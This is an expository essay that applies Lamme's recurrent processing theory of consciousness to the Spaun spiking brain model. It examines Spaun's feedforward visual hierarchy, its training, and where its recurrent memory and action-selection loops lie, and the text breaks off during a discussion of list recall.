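# Recurrent processing theory and the visual system of the Spaun brain model

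## Recurrent processing theory and the Spaun brain model

Recurrent processing theory is an account of what makes seeing conscious. Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, based it on recordings of activity in the visual cortex. He claims that an image becomes an experience when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones. On this account, the first pass of activity up through those areas is unconscious, however far into the brain it gets. Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network) is a simulated brain of 2.5 million spiking neurons, which Chris Eliasmith and six colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada presented in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012). It receives a series of pictures of digits and other characters, and responds by writing with a simulated arm. Given a handwritten 4, Spaun can identify it, hold it in memory,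 count on from it and write down the result. Does Lamme's theory imply that Spaun consciously sees the 4?

For Lamme, whether processing is conscious depends on the route the signals take, not on Spaun's success at the task. Purely feedforward networks, such as the deep networks of computer vision, can do very complex processing, and according to *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States* (2019), researchers commonly agree that such processing is unconscious. Eliasmith and colleagues describe the visual part of Spaun as a hierarchy that compresses the image. The model's recurrent connections are elsewhere, in its working memory and in the circuits that select actions. Whether Spaun's visual processing is conscious under the theory therefore depends on exactly what the theory requires and which recurrent connections count.

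### Seeing and knowing

Phenomenal consciousness is having an experience, such as seeing a shape, whether or not one can report it. Access consciousness is having information available for reporting, reasoning and controlling action. The philosopher Ned Block drew this distinction in 1995. *Consciousness in the Brain* (2026), a review of current theories, still defines the terms similarly, but notes that the field has no universal consensus on them.

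A person looking for her keys on a crowded kitchen table may pay no attention to a blue mug in plain view beside them. If you ask her about the mug, she can tell you at once that it is there and that it is blue, and from then on she has access to it. Lamme's theory implies that she experienced blue even before you asked, provided the mug had set off recurrent activity in her visual cortex. Other theorists hold that without attention she had no experience of the mug, although her visual system held information about it.

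Spaun's memory, reasoning and arm control can all use the identity of a digit, so Spaun has at least some of the functions that define access consciousness. Those functions do not establish that it has phenomenal experience, which is the main subject of Lamme's theory.

### The four stages of visual processing

Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema contrasted feedforward and recurrent processing in 2000. Lamme (2006), in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, used this contrast to propose what consciousness is, and in 2010 he divided visual processing into four stages. He most recently described these stages in Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, a survey in which proponents of five theories each present their own.

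When an image reaches the eye, signals pass up the visual hierarchy from area V1 through V2 and V4 to IT (inferior temporal cortex). This first pass, called the feedforward sweep, takes only about 10 milliseconds per level, according to Lamme, and neurons respond selectively to motion, colour, shape and even faces from their first impulses. If the image attracts attention, the sweep continues into frontal and motor areas and prepares a response. Meanwhile, the higher visual neurons have begun to send signals back down. A V1 neuron that at first registered only a short edge now changes its firing according to the wider scene, such as whether the edge belongs to an object or to the background. Finally, the looping activity may spread to the frontal cortex, and the person can remember the image and talk about it.

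| Stage | What happens | Approximate time after the image appears | Status on Lamme's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superficial feedforward | Visual areas extract features such as orientation, colour and motion | Up to 100 ms | Unconscious |
| 2. Deep feedforward | The sweep reaches frontal and motor areas and prepares actions | About 200 ms | Unconscious |
| 3. Local recurrent | Neurons in the visual areas exchange signals and organise features into figures and objects | About 200 ms | Phenomenally conscious |
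| 4. Widespread recurrent | Frontal areas join the exchange, which allows working memory and report | After local recurrence | Phenomenally and access conscious |

These rough times come from Lamme in the survey by Mudrik and colleagues. In 2006 he wrote that the sweep takes 100 to 150 milliseconds to cross the whole brain, including motor preparation.

"Stage" is a slightly misleading word, because deep feedforward processing and local recurrent processing overlap in time and neither needs the other. Lamme arranges the four stages in a two-by-two scheme. One axis is depth, meaning how far into the brain the information travels, which depends on attention. The other axis is whether the processing is feedforward or recurrent, and only this axis separates unconscious from conscious processing. Under this scheme, shallow recurrent processing can produce an experience that the person cannot report,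 and deep feedforward processing can let visual information control action without any experience. The second case is of most interest for a model that turns pictures of digits into arm movements.

### Why Lamme places experience at the local recurrent stage

Lamme argued by elimination in 2006 that consciousness of an image depends on recurrent activity. When this activity spans the visual areas and the frontal and parietal cortex, people report what they see, and nobody doubts that they are conscious of it. Either the recurrence or the frontal and parietal involvement could explain this. In backward masking, a second image shown after a brief first one makes the first invisible, yet the first can still activate frontal neurons, so frontal activity alone is not enough for consciousness.

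The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the premises support. Masking shows that frontal activity without recurrence is not sufficient for experience. But experience may still require both recurrence and frontal involvement, which is close to what Lamme's main opponents believe.

Lamme has other arguments for linking recurrence to experience. Recurrent activity keeps the neurons on both sides of a connection active at the same time, which is the condition under which the connection strengthens. In his account, images that evoke recurrence therefore change the brain, while images that evoke only a feedforward sweep leave no lasting trace. He finds it hard to see why involving the front of the brain should make a comparable difference. This is a good reason to think recurrence is biologically important, but linking it to experience requires a further premise.

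I find no such gap in the argument that Lamme now puts first, which starts from what conscious vision is like.

Some 30 to 40 visual areas each process a different kind of information, yet a person sees one scene, in which a face has its colour, shape and place all at once. Lamme attributes this unity to local recurrence, because it groups features and separates figures from backgrounds, and he sees nothing in frontal activity that would explain it. He adds that illusions persist even when we know they are illusions, which he thinks is surprising if a global state merges everything we know and see. This second argument is weaker, because broadcasting a percept to other systems need not let those systems change it.

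Two rival families of theory hold that consciousness requires more than recurrent processing in the visual areas. According to global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known proponent is Stanislas Dehaene, information becomes conscious when a network spanning frontal and parietal cortex amplifies it and makes it available across the brain. Activity that stays within the visual areas is therefore at most "preconscious". According to higher-order theories, the organism must also represent itself, in some way, as being in the visual state.

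Lamme concedes in the survey by Mudrik and colleagues that the dispute becomes "almost a matter of taste", because each side starts from a different criterion of consciousness. In 2006 he had proposed to remedy this by giving neural evidence the same weight as behaviour, and suggested that consciousness could even be defined as recurrent processing. Under that definition, a person who denies having noticed an object might still count as having seen it. Lamme argued that such definitions deserve a hearing, without insisting that this one was ultimately correct.

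*A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* states the hypothesis in full generality: a system is phenomenally conscious if and only if it has recurrent processing, meaning that it feeds information from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Very simple machines would meet this definition. Lamme addressed this worry in *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), asking whether theories like his need a "missing ingredient" to exclude lifeless objects. Kozuch, in *A new low*, restricts the theory from the start, calling local recurrence in the visual cortex necessary and sufficient only if certain background conditions hold.

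The survey also classes the theory as a form of functionalism, in which recurrent interactions happen to carry out the relevant functions in most brains. On that reading, consciousness depends on functions such as grouping and perceptual inference, and recurrent loops are how brains perform them. A simulated brain could then have loops that don't perform those functions.

Support for the theory among researchers is mixed. Kozuch reports that it has become less popular, partly because of evidence that seemed to disconfirm it, but adds that competing theories now face problems too. Mudrik and colleagues found more disagreement than agreement among the five theories, even about what consciousness is. They also cite Yaron and colleagues (2022), who could predict from an experiment's methods alone which theory it would support. Lamme's claim that a feedforward sweep is unconscious has much wider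 support than his claim that local recurrence is sufficient for consciousness.

### Four kinds of recurrence

"Recurrent" describes any activity that feeds back on itself, and that covers arrangements of very different sizes. Four of them matter for Spaun.

*Recurrence within a neuron* means that a neuron's voltage depends on its voltage a moment earlier, so the cell keeps a brief trace of its past input without any loop of connections. Every spiking neuron that builds up charge before it fires has this property. If it were enough for experience, Lamme's contrast between feedforward and recurrent processing would no longer separate unconscious from conscious processing.

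*Recurrence within an area* occurs when neurons in the same area excite or inhibit each other through horizontal connections. Such a network can sharpen a pattern or hold it after the input ends.

*Recurrence between sensory areas* combines the ordinary upward connections with top-down feedback, for example from V4 to V2. Neurons in later areas respond to larger and more complex parts of the image, and their feedback changes how neurons in earlier areas process the details.

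*Long-range recurrence* links sensory areas with frontal cortex or structures below the cortex, such as the thalamus. It can carry the effects of attention and the current task. When frontal areas take part, it belongs to Lamme's widespread stage.

Lamme's local recurrence includes both horizontal connections and feedback between sensory areas, and he lists both in 2006 and again in 2025. But when he explains what recurrence achieves, he nearly always describes interactions between higher and lower areas. He does not settle whether horizontal connections within a single visual area would be enough on their own, and a model could easily have only one of the two kinds of connection.

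Not everyone who ties consciousness to loops accepts every loop as a basis for it. *Open and closed loops* (2012) describes a computational model of attention in which signals return to V4 from IT and from the frontal eye fields, an area that helps direct the gaze. These signals boost relevant information and bind features, but the paper denies that the model explains consciousness. It holds that what a loop does within the larger architecture matters as well as where it runs.

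### What Spaun is and does

Eliasmith and colleagues built Spaun to connect brain activity with behaviour. Earlier simulations had reached a billion neurons or more, but none had shown how its spiking neurons could produce a variety of specific behaviours. Their 2012 paper does not discuss consciousness, so any judgement about whether Spaun is conscious comes from applying someone else's theory to their model.

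Each input is a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten or typed character, shown for 150 milliseconds and followed by a blank of the same length. An "A" followed by a number specifies which of eight tasks Spaun must perform. The arm has mass, length and inertia, so the model must produce forces at the joints to move it.

| Code | Task | What Spaun has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Copy drawing | Write the digit in the style of the original handwriting |
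| A1 | Image recognition | Write the digit in Spaun's default style |
| A2 | Reinforcement learning | Find out by trial which of three choices pays best |
| A3 | Serial working memory | Reproduce a list of digits in order |
| A4 | Counting | Count on from one number by another and write the sum |
| A5 | Question answering | Give the digit at a certain position in a list, or the position of a certain digit |
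| A6 | Rapid variable creation | Infer a rule from examples such as 0 0 7 4 → 7 4 and apply it to a new string |
| A7 | Fluid reasoning | Complete a pattern such as 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? |

The same model performs all eight tasks, in any order, without adjustment between them. It recognises 94% of previously unseen handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for people. On the fluid reasoning task, its adjusted score is 88%, close to the 89% that people average on comparable problems from a standard intelligence test.

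Spaun cannot learn a new task, and its concepts hardly extend beyond the digits 0 to 9. Its attention and eye position are fixed, so it cannot control its visual input. Its connection strengths change only during the reinforcement learning task.

### How spiking neurons carry vectors

A spiking neuron accumulates input and emits a brief pulse, called a spike, when the total crosses a threshold. Because one neuron conveys little, Spaun uses populations of neurons, each of which represents a vector (an ordered list of numbers). Eliasmith and Charles Anderson developed this method, the Neural Engineering Framework.

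Every neuron in a population has a preferred direction, the vector that excites it most. If the population is to represent the vector $x$, the input to neuron $i$ is

$J_i = \alpha_i (e_i \cdot x) + b_i$

where $e_i$ is the preferred direction, $\alpha_i$ sets the neuron's sensitivity and $b_i$ is a constant background input. The dot product $e_i \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points in the preferred direction, and the neuron then fires fast. To read the vector back, one multiplies each neuron's activity $a_i$ by a weighting vector $d_i$ and adds up the results:

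$\hat{x} = \sum_i a_i d_i$

An optimisation procedure sets the weights $d_i$ to make the estimate $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$ across the range of values the population must represent.

The same spikes can also yield a function of $x$. Take a population that represents a single number between −1 and 1. One set of weights recovers the number, and another set, applied to the same activity, gives its square. To send the square to a second population, the modeller sets the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ at

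$w_{ji} = \alpha_j (e_j \cdot d_i^{f})$

where $d_i^{f}$ are the weights for the function $f$, here squaring. The connections then perform the calculation as the spikes pass through them, and no separate component ever reads out the vector. The recipe works equally well for connections that run from a population back to itself. Eliasmith and colleagues say that a biologically plausible learning rule could also have found the connection strengths, but they used optimisation because it is more efficient.

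### Semantic pointers

Spaun's parts exchange semantic pointers, which are compressed vectors carried by populations of neurons. Much of the original information can be recovered from them. The visual hierarchy makes a semantic pointer from each image in a few steps that reduce many pixel values to a short list of features. This visual pointer keeps enough detail for Spaun to copy the style of a handwritten digit. Another part of the model maps it to a conceptual pointer, such as TWO, that stands for the digit however it is written.

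Semantic pointers can also combine. If Spaun has to remember the list 4, 2, it binds each digit to its position and adds the results:

memory = FOUR ⊗ P1 + TWO ⊗ P2

The symbol ⊗ stands for circular convolution, an operation that combines two vectors into a third of the same length, and P1 and P2 are vectors for the first and second positions. The sum is also a single vector of that length, however long the list. To recall the second digit, Spaun approximately reverses the binding with P2 and gets a vector close to TWO, with noise from the rest of the list. Spaun can usually still identify the digit. Like people, it recalls the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. In a comparison with published data on human memory, 17 of the 22 human averages fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals.

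## How Spaun turns an image into fifty numbers

Spaun converts an image, such as a handwritten 4, into a visual pointer, which is a list of fifty numbers. The image itself has 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 grid. (The figure of 728 in the supplement to the 2012 paper is a misprint.) Four layers of units do the conversion, and Eliasmith and colleagues name them after areas of the visual hierarchy: V1 (1000 units), V2 (500), V4 (300) and IT (50).

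The first step lengthens the description of the image from 784 numbers to 1000. Eliasmith and colleagues point out that V1 in the brain also has more dimensions than its input. Compression begins at V2, and by IT the description is about a sixteenth of its original length.

### From pixels to features

A unit in these layers is much simpler than a neuron. It multiplies each number in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant of its own, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Hunsberger (2015), in *How to Train Spaun's Visual System*, a tutorial from Eliasmith's laboratory, writes this as

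$h_j = \sigma\left(\sum_i w_{ij} v_i + c_j\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$

where $v_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between that pixel and unit $j$, and $c_j$ is the unit's constant.

For example, a unit with inputs from only three pixels, weights of 2, 1 and −3, and a constant of −1 would detect a bit of pen stroke with a gap beside it. If the first two pixels are bright and the third is dark, the total is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the unit's value is 0.88. If the third pixel is bright too, the total falls to −1 and the value to 0.27.

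Each later layer applies the same equation to the output of the layer below, so V2 responds to combinations of V1 features, and so on upwards. With the weights of a layer collected into a matrix $W$, the whole hierarchy is four lines long:

| Layer | Units | Equation | Weights, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1000 | $h_1 = \sigma(W_1 v + c_1)$ | 784,000 |
| V2 | 500 | $h_2 = \sigma(W_2 h_1 + c_2)$ | 500,000 |
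| V4 | 300 | $h_3 = \sigma(W_3 h_2 + c_3)$ | 150,000 |
| IT | 50 | $h_4 = \sigma(W_4 h_3 + c_4)$ | 15,000 |

The last column assumes that every unit connects to every unit in the layer below. Eliasmith and colleagues describe their network as sparse, so the true numbers may be lower. They also don't give the equations for Spaun's layers, and designers of such networks sometimes leave the squashing function out of the top layer. Regardless of these details, each line of the table takes its input from the line above it, and the equations for V1, V2 and V4 use nothing computed at IT.

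Similar images produce similar lists of fifty numbers at the top of the visual system, though none of the numbers has a name such as "vertical stroke". Xuan Choo, one of Spaun's builders, explains on the website of Eliasmith's laboratory, the Computational Neuroscience Research Group, that the visual system groups similar-looking digits together in a high-dimensional space. Two 4s in the same handwriting therefore end up close to each other, and a 4 with a closed top may end up near the 9s.

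Eliasmith and colleagues tested how closely the first layer resembles the brain's V1. They embedded a V1 layer in spiking neurons and worked out which pattern each neuron preferred. The preferred patterns varied in orientation, position and spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are), and the same analysis of recordings from monkeys gave similar pictures. The supplement has no such comparison for V2 or V4, so those two names are justified mostly by the layers' place in the sequence.

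### How the layers learned their weights

Spaun's builders trained only its visual hierarchy. In other parts, such as working memory, they defined the compression themselves. For vision, they used restricted Boltzmann machines, which are two-layer networks that learn a statistical model of the images shown to them. One layer holds the image, and the other, called the hidden layer, holds its features.

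Such a machine assigns an energy to every combination of an image $v$ and a set of features $h$:

$E(v,h) = -\sum_{i,j} v_i w_{ij} h_j - \sum_i b_i v_i - \sum_j c_j h_j$

The energy is low when pixels and features with positive weights between them are active together. Low energy means high probability, because

$p(v,h) = \frac{e^{-E(v,h)}}{Z}$

where $Z$ adds up $e^{-E}$ over all possible combinations, so that the probabilities sum to one. The formula for the energy multiplies pixels by features but never one feature by another. This is the restriction in the machine's name, and it means that units in the same layer do not influence each other directly. A stack of these machines has no horizontal connections of the kind that Lamme includes in local recurrence.

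Training adjusts the weights so that real images become more probable. The ideal change in a weight is

$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\left(\langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{model}}\right)$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. The first average measures how often pixel $i$ and feature $j$ are active together when real images drive the machine. The second measures how often the machine's own model of the world makes them active together. Computing the second average exactly is hopeless. If every unit were simply on or off, a machine with 784 pixels and 1000 features would have $2^{1784}$ combinations, a number with 538 digits.

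Hunsberger's tutorial uses a shortcut called contrastive divergence. The method computes features from a real image, reconstructs an image from them, and then computes the features of the reconstruction, which stands in for the machine's model. It strengthens connections that were active in the real image and weakens those that were active in the reconstruction, so the changes cancel once the two agree.

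When the first machine has learned its features, these become the input "images" for the second, and the procedure repeats up to IT. Hunsberger notes that layers trained one at a time may not work together as well as they could, so a final stage tunes the whole stack as an autoencoder. The network compresses an image to fifty numbers, then expands them through layers of 300, 500 and 1000 units to produce 784 pixels. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between these pixels and the original ones. Working backwards from the output layer, backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and in which direction to change it.

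Eliasmith and colleagues trained their autoencoder on natural images and on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Choo mentions only MNIST and gives its size as about 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. Neither contrastive divergence nor the autoencoder needs labels showing which digit is in an image. The network learns what digits look like, and another part of Spaun links the images to concepts.

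Spaun correctly recognizes 94% of MNIST digits that were not used in its training. The human figure that Eliasmith and colleagues cite comes from a study of a different set of digits, so the four-point gap is only a rough comparison. The 94% also covers the whole recognition task, in which errors can occur both before and after Spaun produces the fifty numbers. It is still good enough evidence that a single pass up the visual hierarchy preserves most of the information needed to tell a 4 from a 9.

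During this training, signals travel downwards as contrastive divergence reconstructs images from features and backpropagation carries errors from later layers to earlier ones. Training was finished before Spaun performed any task, so these processes do not create loops in the network that Spaun uses to perform them.

### Running the weights downwards

A restricted Boltzmann machine can also run in reverse with the same weights. Given the features, it computes the image:

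$v_i = \sigma\left(\sum_j w_{ij} h_j + b_i\right)$

If the unit in the three-pixel example is fully on and the pixels' own constants are zero, the three pixels take the values 0.88, 0.73 and 0.05. The unit now produces the kind of pattern it previously detected, a bit of stroke beside a gap. Repeating this operation layer by layer, starting from fifty numbers at IT, produces a complete picture of a digit.

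For recurrent processing theory, this is the most interesting thing about Spaun's vision, because weights that turn IT activity into V1 activity are a candidate for top-down feedback. Backpropagation can change the upward and downward halves of an autoencoder separately, and Eliasmith and colleagues do not say whether the two halves still shared weights after tuning. Either way, downward weights existed at the end of training. The question is whether the running model ever uses them.

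The 2012 paper gives no sign that Spaun runs its visual hierarchy from top to bottom. Its diagram of the functional architecture includes the visual hierarchy, which the text describes only as compressing images. Spaun decompresses information elsewhere, when it extracts an item from working memory and when it turns a short motor command into forces at the joints. The Computational Neuroscience Research Group's page on its semantic pointer architecture describes the motor step as "dereferencing" a semantic pointer, meaning recovering the detail behind it, by going down the motor hierarchy. Spaun's builders were therefore willing to run a hierarchy from top to bottom, and in the published design they did so for the arm.

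Spaun does not seem to need the downward visual weights even for copy drawing, the task most likely to use them, in which it reproduces the style of a handwritten digit. The arm follows a path, so it does not need a grid of pixels. Eliasmith and colleagues report that the visual features are available to drive Spaun's movements, and they do not describe an intermediate step that regenerates the image.

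Two other sources mention images that come out of the model. The figure list of the patent *Methods and systems for artificial cognition* pairs the original images for a copy drawing task with an array of "generated image representations". The wording fits pictures made by the downward weights, but it leaves open whether Spaun produced them while running. In the talk *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith (2023) showed a video of the newer Spaun with a picture laid over the activity of its visual cortex, and explained that this was the image one would infer from the spikes alone. Such a picture is reconstructed outside the model to help the audience, and it doesn't change what V1 does next. The 2012 supplement likewise describes the conceptual labels in its graphs as being for visualisation only.

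So the downward direction was part of training and may have supplied some illustrations, while the documented model does its seeing without it.

### Only the top layer spikes

Eliasmith and colleagues built only one layer of Spaun's visual system, IT, from spiking neurons, although the model is known for having 2.5 million of them. The three lower layers, V1, V2 and V4, pass lists of numbers to one another, as in the original trained network, with neural dynamics added so that the values take time to rise and fall.

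The team left out spiking versions of the lower layers because of limited computing power. These would have needed about 250,000 more neurons, a tenth of the size of the whole model. Spaun already took up about 24 gigabytes of memory, and only two computing clusters available to the group could load it. Simulating one second of Spaun's activity took about two and a half hours. With more computing power, the team could have included the spiking layers, since it had a method for turning any such layer into spiking neurons and had used it on V1 to compare it with monkey data.

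Later accounts by the same people are less precise about this detail. Choo writes on the lab's website that Spaun runs entirely on spiking neurons. Eliasmith said in 2023 that only a small part of the original model's motor system was not spiking. The supplement is more specific and was written alongside the model, so it deserves more trust here.

IT itself has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, whose accumulated charge leaks away with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. During one of the reasoning tasks, the irregularity of their firing fell within the range typical of real neurons. Eliasmith and colleagues add that, across the model as a whole, close inspection can still distinguish the spike trains from real ones because the model's neurons fire too regularly and too fast.

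The original Spaun has no simulated neurons in three of the four areas that Lamme's local recurrence would involve (IT, V4, V2 and V1). This gap is awkward for a theory about signals between neurons in visual areas.

### How long the image lingers

Activity in IT continues after an image disappears. A one-way chain of slow stages is enough to produce this, so the continued activity alone is not evidence of recurrence.

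Eliasmith and colleagues gave most of Spaun's connections a time constant of 10 milliseconds, a value typical of a fast type of receptor for the neurotransmitter glutamate. Suppose, as an approximation, that the visual hierarchy consists of four linear stages in a row, each with this time constant $\tau$ and each fed only by the one before. If the image has been on long enough for the activity to settle, the fraction of the response that remains at the last stage $t$ milliseconds after the image goes is

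$R(t) = e^{-t/\tau}\left(1 + \frac{t}{\tau} + \frac{(t/\tau)^2}{2} + \frac{(t/\tau)^3}{6}\right)$

After 50 milliseconds, $t/\tau$ is 5. The bracket comes to 39.3 and $e^{-5}$ is 0.0067, so about 26% of the response remains. After 100 milliseconds about 1% remains.

| Time after the image goes | Remaining with one stage | Remaining with four stages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 14% | 86% |
| 50 ms | 0.7% | about 26% |
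| 100 ms | less than 0.01% | 1% |
| 150 ms | less than 0.01% | 0.02% |

The image persists longer in the chain than in a single stage because each layer keeps receiving the fading output of the one below. The chain also delays the response when the image arrives, so IT takes about 37 milliseconds to reach half of its full response. This is roughly in line with the 10 milliseconds per level that Lamme gives for the feedforward sweep in the brain.

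On these figures, the response settles fully within the 150 milliseconds for which Spaun sees a character, and almost none of it is left by the end of the blank that follows. To remember a digit for longer, Spaun has to pass it to working memory.

The calculation treats the layers as linear, but the real layers squash their totals. A blank screen is also an input, so the percentages describe the fading difference between the response to a digit and the response to a blank. The supplement also mentions dynamics in the three lower layers without giving their time constants, and the result is sensitive to these. If one of the four stages had a time constant of 50 milliseconds, the value that Eliasmith and colleagues use for recurrent connections, about two-thirds of the response would remain after 50 milliseconds. Still, in every version of the calculation, activity outlasts the image without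 any signal going back down. A lingering response therefore doesn't prove that Spaun's vision is recurrent, and anyone looking for recurrence there would need to find the recurrent connections.

### The vision of Spaun 2.0

In his doctoral thesis, *Spaun 2.0*, Choo (2018) rebuilt and extended the model. The final version has about 6.6 million neurons and performs 12 tasks. (In 2023, Eliasmith gave the number as 6.3 million, with about 20 billion connections.) One extension is a visual system for full-colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each image contains 196,608 numbers, about 250 times as many as a picture of a digit.

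The model's vision for digits also changed. The original was an autoencoder, trained to reproduce the image, but in a forum post, *Numeric Vector Classification using SPA*, Choo describes the newer network as a classifier, trained to name the digit. The classifier has ten possible answers, 0 to 9. Spaun also has to read the letters and symbols that tell it what to do, such as A and the question mark, and none of these were in the training set. Choo found that he could use the activity of the classifier's second-to-last layer instead of its answers, because the unfamiliar symbols produced patterns there that were distinct enough to identify without further training. After some rescaling, that activity is the visual semantic pointer, and an associative memory converts it into the vectors that the rest of Spaun uses.

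This change makes the downward direction even less relevant. An autoencoder must rebuild the image during training, whereas a classifier only has to name it correctly, so it can discard any detail that doesn't help.

According to Eliasmith, Spaun 2.0 recognises characters as accurately as people do and is built entirely from spiking neurons. The colour system sorts images into a thousand categories. He says it performs less well than the best non-spiking networks but is still competitive, and that its neurons are tuned similarly to neurons in animal cortex.

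Backpropagation relies on calculating how much a unit's output changes when its input changes slightly. This calculation fails for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which does not fire until its input reaches a threshold, where the slope of its firing rate is infinite. To train a network of spiking neurons, Hunsberger's tutorial therefore uses "soft" neurons during training, whose response curve bends smoothly at the threshold and can be made arbitrarily close to the real one. He also adds noise during training to prepare the network for the variability of spikes. After training, real spiking neurons replace the soft ones.

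Hunsberger developed this method in *Spiking Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a thesis that Eliasmith supervised. He applied it to convolutional networks, which use the same small set of feature detectors at every position in the image. One of these was a modified version of AlexNet, a well-known feedforward network for classifying photographs. Nengo, the software project behind Spaun, has released a network of this type as *ImageNet ILSVRC-2012 classifier with a spiking CNN*. The 2012 ImageNet competition used a thousand categories, the same number that Eliasmith gives for Spaun 2.0. Spaun 2.0 therefore probably uses one of these networks or a close relative to process colour images, but neither Choo's summary of his thesis nor Eliasmith's talk identifies the network or lists its layers.

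If the identification is right, the newer visual system is as one-directional as the old one. The feedback connections in the part of Hunsberger's thesis on "feedback alignment" carry error signals used to adjust the weights of lower layers, as a more biological substitute for backpropagation. They are used for learning, not for interpreting the image that the network is currently processing. Eliasmith also mentions no top-down visual signal when he goes through the model. He says that the overall architecture has hardly changed since the original, and he describes vision as he did in 2012, as compression through successive layers from V1 upwards.

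There is no sign of a third version of Spaun. Eliasmith was still presenting Spaun 2.0 in March 2023, and the description of his 2025 interview with EE Times, *An Architecture for Building Brains from Top to Bottom?*, mentions his methods for building such models but no new Spaun.

### What only the code can settle

Spaun's designers wrote the published descriptions, so these are good evidence of what they meant to build, including the layer sizes, the training method and the choice to make only IT spike. It is harder to establish from them what the model lacks. Eliasmith and colleagues never say that Spaun has no connections from IT back to V4. They describe only signals going up, so readers must infer that none come back down. The inference is strong for the original model, because a paper about biological realism would probably have mentioned a working feedback path. It is weaker for the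 colour vision of Spaun 2.0, where even the layers are uncertain.

The laboratory has released both versions, as *Spaun 1.0* and *Spaun2.0*. Their introductory notes explain how to start a simulation but don't describe the wiring of the visual layers, which is in the source files. Those files, or the chapter on Spaun in Eliasmith's book *How to Build a Brain*, could still show a downward connection; its absence is unconfirmed.

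A machine with 2 gigabytes of memory would be enough to check Spaun's visual system for downward connections. The notes for the original explain that the model can load on such a machine if its vectors are cut from 512 numbers to 4. It would then be too crude to perform its tasks properly, but one could still list its connections and look for any that run from a higher visual layer to a lower one. Checking a file of trained weights would not be enough, because the file may well contain downward weights even if the model never uses them.

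## Where Spaun has recurrent connections

Spaun's recurrent connections lie outside its visual layers, and Eliasmith and colleagues describe three main kinds. Memory networks feed their activity back into themselves, which lets them hold a digit or a list after the image has gone. A similar network averages the rules that Spaun infers from examples. The action-selection loop runs from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back to the cortex, and it controls where information flows next.

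| Loop | Brain areas it represents | What goes in | What circulates | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Parietal and prefrontal cortex | Digits with their positions, the current task and goals | The stored vector | Action selection, the transformation network and, after decoding, the arm |
| Transformation network | Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex | Pairs of vectors to compare | A running average of the relation between them | The circuits that work out and write the answer |
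| Action selection | Basal ganglia and thalamus, with the cortex | The current contents of visual and memory areas | Each choice of action and its effect on memory | The routes between parts of the cortex |

Eliasmith and colleagues describe no connection from any of these loops to V1, V2, V4 or IT.

### How a loop holds a value

A population of neurons with no recurrent connections retains its input for only a fraction of a second. To turn the population into a memory, the modeller connects it to itself. Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith (2012) explain in their conference paper *Spaun* that these connections should send the population the vector it already represents, so that it keeps representing that vector when no other input arrives. Such a network is called an attractor network. All of Spaun's memory systems are of this type, and Stewart and colleagues count eight of them.

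How long the memory lasts depends on how faithfully the loop reproduces the vector. Eliasmith and colleagues do not set out the calculation, but a simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose that a population represents a single number $x$, and that its synapses have a time constant $T$. The loop returns $g$ times the current value, where $g$ is the feedback gain, and $u$ is any input from outside. Then

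$T \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + gx + u$

The term $-x$ is the natural decay, and $gx$ is what the loop puts back. Once the input stops, $u$ is zero and the solution is

$x(t) = x(0)\, e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{T}{1-g}$

Eliasmith and colleagues give Spaun's recurrent connections a time constant of 50 milliseconds and report that working memory decays with a time constant of about 5 seconds. They do not state the gain. If the memory's time constant equals the connections' time constant divided by one minus the gain, a gain of 0.99 would fit both figures, since 50 milliseconds divided by 0.01 is 5 seconds.

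| Feedback gain | Time constant of the memory | Remaining after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 50 ms | Practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 0.5 s | 2% |
| 0.98 | 2.5 s | 45% |
| 0.99 | 5 s | 67% |
| 0.999 | 50 s | 96% |

Small errors in the gain have large effects. A drop from 0.99 to 0.98 halves how long the memory lasts, and a gain above 1 makes the value grow until the neurons cannot fire any faster. Slow synapses help because the gain can be less precise. With the 10-millisecond synapses that Spaun uses for most other connections, a 5-second memory would need a gain of 0.998.

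The same equation describes how the memory fills up. If a constant input $u$ arrives for 150 milliseconds, the time Spaun is shown each image, $x$ rises to about $3u$, and it would keep rising if the input continued. Because the network adds up all the input it receives, something has to control when input reaches it. According to Eliasmith and colleagues, the model's dynamics require each image to stay on for at least 150 milliseconds for Spaun to encode it in working memory.

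The loop stores a vector by doing this for every number in the list at once. Real spikes are noisier than the equation allows, and neurons saturate, meaning a stronger input eventually stops raising their firing rate.

Eliasmith and colleagues also compared the memory networks with recordings from animals. The circuit they based the networks on reproduces the varied activity of single neurons involved in remembering touch. They also analysed the rhythms of the model's spikes during a memory task and found that fast activity rose during the delay, as it did in recordings from macaque monkeys analysed the same way. These comparisons make the loops more credible as models of memory, but they are not evidence about whether Spaun's visual areas should have loops too.

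### Why one decay rate is too simple

Spaun, like people, recalls the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. A single fading memory would explain only the advantage for the end. Spaun receives a new digit every 300 milliseconds, so the first of seven digits has been in memory 1.8 seconds longer than the last. With a 5-second time constant, the first digit would be only 70% as strong as the last.

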